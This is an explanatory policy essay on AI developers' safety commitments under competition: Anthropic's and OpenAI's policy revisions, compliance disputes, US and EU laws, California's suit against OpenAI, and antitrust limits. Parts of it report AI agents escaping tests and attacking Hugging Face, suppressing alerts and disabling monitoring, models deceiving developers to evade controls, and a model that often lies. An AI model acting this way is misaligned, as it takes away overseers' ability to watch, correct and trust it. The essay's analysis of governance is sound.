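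Anthropic passed the survival test easily. The appeals court noted reports that the company's value had risen to more than $900 billion since the exclusion. It did less well on the difference test, because the department signed with its rival OpenAI almost at once. Anthropic's refusal may have influenced OpenAI's terms, especially the wording on purchased data, but the department still got an "all lawful purposes" contract. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

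Any customer can take its money elsewhere, but the government can also threaten to take control of a supplier's product or tell other companies to stop using it in their work. National Law Review expects some government contractors to drop Anthropic's products entirely because they can't tell how far the ban extends. The government's threat was more credible because it could buy from Anthropic's competitors, but much of the pressure came from its legal powers.

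### What people will pay for

Experiments can put a price on safeguards before anyone has to sell them. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, each participant made six choices between two imaginary AI plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, in whether people at the company reviewed conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. The researchers estimated how each feature changed a plan's appeal and converted the result into money:

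willingness to pay = gain in appeal from the feature ÷ loss in appeal from one extra dollar

In a hypothetical example, if a feature adds 0.30 to a plan's appeal and each extra dollar a month subtracts 0.05, people will pay up to $6 a month for the feature.

The same method could estimate how much capability buyers would give up for a safer product, which is an input to the two-developer game. If one point of capability adds 0.10 to a product's appeal and a lower chance of failure adds 0.30, buyers value the lower chance of failure as much as 3 points of capability, as in the earlier example.

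One feature in this experiment shows how customers' interests can conflict with oversight. Someone who wants privacy may prefer a plan under which nobody at the company reads their conversations, but reading conversations is one way for a developer to find misuse or a misbehaving model. Such a customer could push for less oversight even though they care a great deal about their own protection.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) found that people will pay for a label guaranteeing that an AI service won't leak their data. When participants could bid for the label, those who chose to use the service bid more than those who didn't, the opposite of what theory predicts. On average, users paid more than the label was worth to them financially. However, the label ruled out a leak entirely, which few real certificates can do, and people might pay less for one that only makes a leak less likely.

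People may also pay more readily for AI they trust. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of the tasks people would hand to AI agents, respondents who trusted AI more were more often willing to pay a monthly fee. Respondents would pay most for help at work, a median of $8.99 a month. The link between trust and willingness to pay gives developers a reason to look trustworthy, but marketing might raise trust as effectively as oversight does.

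### The buyer's risk and everyone else's

A data leak harms the person who buys the label. Users in the *Hedwig* survey also worried mainly about their own work: subtle bugs that get through review (13 of 21), a weaker grasp of their own code (12), and security vulnerabilities (10), though a vulnerability can hurt a company's customers too. None of this shows how much people would pay to prevent harm that falls entirely on strangers.

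People sometimes take more care when their work affects others. An engineer in Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. But when Claude reviews a pull request for him, he goes back to checking each response by hand, because that work affects other teams. His colleagues know who he is and can complain if he gets it wrong, while a stranger harmed by an agent may never find out whose agent it was.

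Customers already give AI systems many consequential tasks, which are those that affect others or are hard to undo. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a Stanford University study of how people use Claude, based on data from April and May 2026. People delegated consequential tasks in more than half of conversations, although earlier research had suggested that they mostly kept such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, however, the person set the direction and Claude assisted, so people usually kept control of the consequential tasks they delegated.

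What people buy can also differ from what they would support as citizens. Suppose a monitor costs a user $5 a month and prevents $2 of expected harm to that user and $12 to other people. A user who cares only about their own interests won't buy it, but they would if they gave harm to others more than a quarter of the weight they give harm to themselves.

Now suppose a law required every user to buy the monitor. The selfish user still pays $5 and avoids $2 of harm from their own agent, but is also safer from everyone else's agents. If that saves them another $12, they are $9 better off, so they would vote for the law even though they wouldn't buy the monitor without it.

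The same reasoning applies to the pace of AI development. A person can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then subscribe to the newest model, because by cancelling they would lose a useful tool without noticeably slowing development. Their purchase is good evidence of what they want for themselves at the current price, but it doesn't show that they would oppose a minimum standard that applied to everyone.

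## Whether companies' own safety commitments hold

A developer can try to protect its later decisions from competitive pressure by making a promise while the pressure is still weak. Its leaders might announce that they will stop training if a model becomes dangerous before they have safeguards for it. If they keep the promise, the values they held when they made it will still shape the company's decisions years later, when a rival is close behind and investors are impatient.

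For a safety commitment to hold, the company has to fix a threshold in advance. A promise like "We won't release an unsafe model" lets the company decide what counts as unsafe on the day it wants to release a model. Outsiders also need to be able to check whether a model has crossed the threshold and what the company did about it. And the company has to lose more by breaking the promise than it gains. In the two-developer game with *k* at 2, that means losing more than 4 in fines, customers, staff or trust.

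Safety commitments are hard to write well. A threshold precise enough for outsiders to check may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a company that reserves the right to correct the threshold can use that right to drop it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) tied safeguards to capability thresholds. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These protect against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by criminals and other non-state groups.

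If Anthropic couldn't put these safeguards in place immediately, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could approve stopgaps that gave the same assurance. If the stopgaps failed, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

Anthropic had several ways out of the promise. The same two executives judged whether the company had met the standard, and the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to protect the company's mission. A footnote also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

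In February 2026, the company replaced this text with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training; if stopgaps fail, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Promise to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | No promise to delay |
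| Safeguards for much more dangerous models | Required, but largely undefined | Recommended for the whole industry; Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them alone |
| Public reporting | Summaries of safety reports when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic says it will delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. The term at first meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it says it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it says it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

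Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. A promise would matter most there, because Dafoe's curve is steepest in a close race. Anthropic has committed to restraint when it is far ahead or when its rivals are already being careful. It has since added that it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, but whoever runs the company at the time would decide.

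### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had found the thresholds harder to apply than it expected. It explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that they pose little risk, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

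Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that no company could achieve some safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more revealing reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can distort the measurements it depends on when the company makes them itself.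 That is a reason to drop the promise or to have someone else do the measuring.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development mainly because of competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

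The two-developer game shows when that argument works. With *k* at 2 and each developer's failure risk growing with its number of customers, the risks of a careful developer and a careless one add up to 2.8%. If the careful developer pauses sales and all its customers go to its rival, the total rises to 4%.

However, a developer with a policy like Anthropic's would pause only when its own safeguards fell short. If its product was then as risky as its rival's, the total risk would be 4% whether it paused or not, and if its product was riskier, pausing would make everyone safer. So the defence depends on the developer's substandard model still being safer than whatever replaces it. It also assumes that the rival wouldn't slow down after its closest competitor paused.

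### Was it ever binding?

Critics reply that a promise companies drop under pressure was never binding. Gallagher works for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies. She cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*) that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

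Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old promise in practice. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. This also matters for Anthropic's defence of the change, because Anthropic says it wants collective action, and companies are less likely to agree to that if they expect each other's promises to lapse.

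Still, the old policy influenced Anthropic's decisions. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards although it wasn't sure the model needed them, and it says the policy pushed it to develop better filters to block help with weapons. Anthropic kept to the policy while doing so was manageable, but dropped the demanding part before it had to comply with it.

Smaller changes had followed a similar pattern. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4, it had published capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked (*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*).

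In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of theft would hardly affect it. That may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that changes a standard just before it first applies is correcting a mistake or avoiding an inconvenience.

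### A threshold reached in November

Anthropic has also had trouble defining the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. It reworded that threshold in April and again in July 2026, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The threshold is now met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

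Doubling the rate of progress is a higher threshold than it sounds, because it means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, their combined effect is a ninefold increase, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as met if automation merely kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

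Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reports that Anthropic warned in a stock-market filing on 2 November that it might be approaching this threshold. In an updated filing on 10 November, it indicated that the threshold should be treated as reached.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required, at a similar threshold, at least enough security to stop state-backed hackers from stealing the model. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans measures such as keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems, but it promises to delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors. Before the updated filing, Anthropic had already decided to postpone its next training run.

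### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI built a response to careless competitors into its own policy in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. Before doing so, it would:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
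- keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's

The public acknowledgement is useful, because outsiders should at least learn that OpenAI has used the clause. But OpenAI makes the other judgements itself.

The clause accompanied version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI has since published a separate document on legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and plans to keep using and revising the *Preparedness Framework* alongside it. The 2025 framework therefore remains the basis of OpenAI's approach, though not necessarily word for word.

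Suppose two developers each have a clause like this and safeguards that rate 10 on some scale. If each can see the other's safeguards accurately, neither has grounds to lower its own. The clauses then work like the conditional promises in the models of voluntary agreements, and both developers stay at 10.

Suppose each developer knows its own safeguards well but underrates its rival's by 2 points because it sees them only from outside. The first developer thinks its rival is at 8 rather than 10, so it lowers its own safeguards to 9 and believes it is still the more careful one. The second sees 9 as 7 and moves to 8. The first then sees 8 as 6 and moves to 7. Both developers have become less safe while keeping their safeguards above their estimates of the other's. The condition about overall risk might stop the decline, but a company could judge that each small step makes no meaningful difference.

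OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a system, whereas Anthropic's 2025 footnote could apply when a rival was about to pass a threshold. Two developers with footnotes like Anthropic's could both lower their safeguards because each expected the other to pass a threshold.

A single careless frontier developer could free both OpenAI and Anthropic from their safety promises. If that developer released a highly capable model with weak safeguards, OpenAI's clause would allow OpenAI to lower its own safeguards. The promise in Anthropic's current policy to match its competitors would also no longer apply, because it depends on all of them being careful.

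### Disputes over compliance

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found the wording clear. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

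Google's dispute that month was about what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". An updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If she is right, the public used a new model for that week while Google relied on its predecessor's evaluations.

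xAI had a much clearer threshold. In August 2025 it set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the rule didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. So a precise number that outsiders could check made the breach easy to see, but it didn't prevent it.

Breaking a promise can also be very cheap. Gallagher notes that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, makes companies follow the safety frameworks they publish but limits the penalty to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly close to $20 billion when she wrote, so the maximum fine equaled less than half an hour of sales. She also complains that Anthropic satisfies the law with a separate, thinner document, so the more detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy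 have no legal force.

Gallagher is a critic of these companies, but other evaluators have reached a similar conclusion. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got more than a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's July index. The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. The index covers many kinds of safety practice, so an overall grade is a poor guide to whether a company has kept its commitments. Anthropic, for example, had the highest score even though it was one of the four that had weakened theirs.

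### Evaluators with a badge and a laptop

Companies have tried several ways to make their promises harder to drop. The newest is to embed outside evaluators with much the same access as employees, which Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September. Anthropic plans to give them offices, access badges and company laptops, and by late November Amodei reported that the company had begun working with some. OpenAI also backed a bill to make such evaluators compulsory, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

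An embedded evaluator could settle factual disputes like the one over Deep Think, since an evaluator with access to Google's systems could have checked which model it used. It is less clear whether the company would then face consequences for a breach. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies' commitments are firm and public, outside auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour alone. They also need agreed standards of measurement, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and rules that force companies to fix the faults evaluators find.

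METR's study of Anthropic this autumn, a separate arrangement that began earlier, shows how much control a company can keep over what an evaluator publishes. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, and it would apply to much of what an embedded evaluator might want to publish.

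### Reports and trustees

Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to set out the dangers of its models, its safeguards and why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Outside reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and they can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic must commission a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, but since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method of one Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low, and such criticism means readers don't have to rely only on the company's own account.

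In July, Anthropic reduced the number of employees who must receive the unredacted reports from its whole regular staff to a minimum of 200. It has 5,300 employees, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The rest get versions with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited security, but fewer people can now notice if a public report leaves out something important.

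Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals on which it grades itself. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it did so on 6 October, almost three months early. Public goals may well speed up work like this. But this goal didn't require Anthropic to hold back a model, so meeting it is weak evidence of whether the company would keep a promise that did.

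Anthropic's governance rules deal more directly with competitive pressure. If the company wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The trust can appoint four of the seven directors, so it could in principle also have considerable influence over the board. However, it was slow to use this power. Obsolete reports that the trust was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but the company's website listed only four directors in May 2025.

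Shareholders and founders can also abolish the trust, which NPR reports takes the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders' votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model for more tests, founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees. The founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so if that applies here too, they wouldn't need anyone else's support. But any one founder could block the removal.

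## Laws and agreements that bind competitors

When a rival gets close, a company can drop its own safety promises but not its legal obligations. It can still lobby for a weaker law, comply only on paper, or pay the fine. By December 2026, the AI laws in force in Europe and the United States mostly required developers to report what they were doing. The strongest US proposals, which would let the government reject a model or slow its developer down, were still before Congress.

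Rules can affect the choice between capability and oversight in five ways:

- Disclosure: the developer chooses its own operating point but has to report it.
- Floor: nobody may choose less than a set level of oversight.
- Veto: an authority can forbid the training, use or release of a particular model.
- Speed limit: an authority limits how fast capabilities grow, or how soon a new model may help build the next one.
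- Liability: the developer chooses freely but pays for the harm it causes.

Many laws combine several of these. It also matters whether a rule covers internal use, because a company's own researchers usually get a model before its customers do.

### Reporting to regulators

The EU AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, which has a chapter on safety.

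Companies that sign this chapter must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time a model reaches the market, according to TNW. The report covers the company's evaluations and safeguards and any reports from outside evaluators. It also includes five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can form their own view.

The code also calls for companies to report changes that affect how well safeguards work, and its example is a chain of thought that becomes harder for people to read. OpenAI signed the whole code, so for a European release it had to report GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability to a regulator as well as publishing it. But the code sets no limit on how much monitorability a developer may give up. The samples may also reveal least about the models that are hardest to monitor, because once a model stops writing out its reasoning, outsiders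 can read only its inputs and outputs.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion of revenue, 3% is $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. However, the Act exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A model used only to help build its successor could fall within that exemption.

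US states have passed their own laws, which Tam summarises in *United States*. California's law has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, and summarise for the state any catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state attorney general can sue for breaches.

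New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois will add annual audits by independent bodies from 2028. These will check whether a company has complied, so a company with a vague framework might pass easily. Until the audits begin, the states will depend largely on companies and whistleblowers to tell them when something has gone wrong.

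The states also define critical incidents narrowly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares their laws with an early federal draft and notes that the state definitions require actual harm, such as an injury or loss of property. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. If agents escape from a test without causing harm or deceiving their developer, the company may not have to report it.

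### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Licensed private assessors | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
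| Main restriction | Emergency orders | A licence for each release | Federal safety standards |
| Internal use | Orders can restrict it | The licence applies to release | Tests come before internal use |
| Speed | Disclosure and audits of self-improvement | No limit | Limits on growth in capability |

FRONTIER is the least strict of the three. Under the version that Representative Lori Trahan and a Republican colleague introduced in July, a private firm acting as assessor would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgment is very close to deciding where to put the operating point.

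Trahan published a revised outline in November. Continuous assessment would apply to developers that build the most powerful models and have spent at least $5 billion on AI in three years, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Developers would choose their own assessors at first, which would give assessors a reason to be lenient. Commerce would assign assessors once enough of them had licences. If a company didn't fix a persistent fault, Commerce could hold a hearing and then order it to act.

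Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the emergency powers in the July version. Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless Commerce made a fresh finding. Defying one could bring a fine of $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. A gradual loss of monitorability would hardly ever meet the threshold for using these powers, even if it made a later catastrophe harder to prevent.

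Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Its effect would depend on the criteria for approval. A licensing office that checked only whether a model could help build weapons would probably have approved GPT-6 Astra.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to setting a minimum level of oversight. It would let regulators require a company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. Hashim and his co-authors think this would in effect let regulators ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

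But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came out 48 days after Opus 5.5. At that rate, a company could release 11 more models before the rules applied.

Other bills deal with parts of the problem:

- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal centre track how well AI systems do AI research. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on pacing automated AI development.
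- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily a law's definitions can exclude the kind of incident it was meant to address. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

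### Floors that become ceilings

A federal law can also weaken oversight by overriding stricter state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September Senate draft combined a similar override with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. By December, all three leading bills left stronger state laws in place.

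Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, disappointed people who had expected a demanding one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Amodei's November essay asked for considerably more. A company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still prefer one it can easily meet, so the text of a bill is better evidence of what a developer would accept than the developer's general support for regulation.

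*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with 56 of 100 senators and at least 259 representatives. President Trump dislikes rules that might slow the industry. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so a bill's supporters would need at least 11 senators and about 31 representatives from outside the Democratic majority. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports no consensus yet on what a final law should contain.

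### California against OpenAI

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, using two existing laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If he is right, OpenAI chose too little oversight for its internal tests because it wanted to move quickly.

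When California attorney general Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement didn't prevent the hack, and it didn't apply to OpenAI's competitors.

California says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the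 other remedies probably matter more. California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices.

The profits may be hard to identify because an internal test has no customers. An order to change practices would affect OpenAI's choice more. To decide the nuisance claim, the court may have to weigh the possible harm from unsafe testing against its social value, as the state argues in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). A judge would then be assessing an operating point that OpenAI chose months or years earlier. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

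OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Its complaint has some merit, because a suit against one company makes weak oversight more expensive for its rivals only if they expect to be sued too.

Liability can also discourage disclosure. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. The complaint also cites the company's research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less. A law requiring all developers to report such failures would remove the advantage of withholding them.

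### Agreements among companies

In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on AI with Trump. Few earlier promises had covered so many close rivals. But the accord is voluntary and consists mainly of measures such as internal and external safety audits. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

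An auditor can report how a company chose its operating point, but can't set a minimum unless the companies agree on one. Companies may be under more pressure to follow the accord than its voluntary status suggests, since Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's licences would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. Those that depend on the government's goodwill may treat its requests as orders. But companies can't rely on this arrangement to restrain their rivals, because a president can change it at any time.

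Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision. That authority can fine or expel brokers, and expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most brokers to belong. A similar body for AI would have much less power if a developer could leave after failing a test and release its model anyway.

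In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed shared capability thresholds. Each company has mostly set its own. Sharing them would make it harder for a company to lower its standards because it thinks its rivals' are lower. But every developer near a threshold would have a reason to conclude that its model falls just short of it. Holden Karnofsky described that pressure at Anthropic even when the company had written the threshold itself. A shared threshold would therefore need outside testers.

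### When safety looks like a cartel

Competition law makes such agreements risky. If both companies in the two-developer game agree to choose high oversight at *k* = 2, customers get products with a capability of 95 instead of 100, and each developer ends up with 48 instead of 42. To a competition lawyer, this looks like a cartel, because rivals have agreed to sell something worse and make more money as a result. The agreement also reduces outsiders' expected losses by 48, but that benefit doesn't show up in the market.

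The main US law on agreements between competitors is the Sherman Act, which prohibits those that unreasonably restrain trade. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* explains that courts usually ask whether a collaboration stays reasonably close to its legitimate purpose, and whether the companies setting a standard have designed it to suit themselves. A court can reject an agreement even if everyone who signed it was sincere. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings.

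An agreement on how to measure monitorability is therefore probably much safer legally than an agreement to delay releases, but a delay would do more to relieve competitive pressure.

Companies also lack official guidance. In December 2024, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including the "safety zones" for arrangements they were unlikely to challenge. The agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026. The comment period closed in May, but they had issued nothing by about July.

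One research group suggested protecting research collaborations whose members have no more than 25% of the market. That wouldn't help the leading AI developers much, because companies with the rest of the market could keep racing. Congress could instead pass an exemption for safety agreements, or set the safety rules itself. Trump's signature on the September accord is a poor substitute for either, because state attorneys general and private companies can still sue under the Sherman Act.

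### Rivals outside the rules

A US law could in principle cover foreign developers. The July version of FRONTIER applies to any organisation in interstate or foreign commerce that trains a large enough model, and the EU's rules apply to Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. But US inspectors can't enter a laboratory in Beijing, and a fine has little effect on a company with no assets or business in the country that imposes it.

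Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw their copies or shut them down, so a veto has to come before release. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if an operator that offers it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and a developer that gives its model away could easily stay below that threshold. The EU's AI Act is stricter because its exemption for open-source models doesn't apply to those with systemic risk.

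Export controls are meant to slow Chinese developers by limiting their supply of chips. They don't require any oversight, and the US has applied them inconsistently. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November, the department acted against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

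Only Chinese law or an international agreement could set minimum standards for developers in China. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

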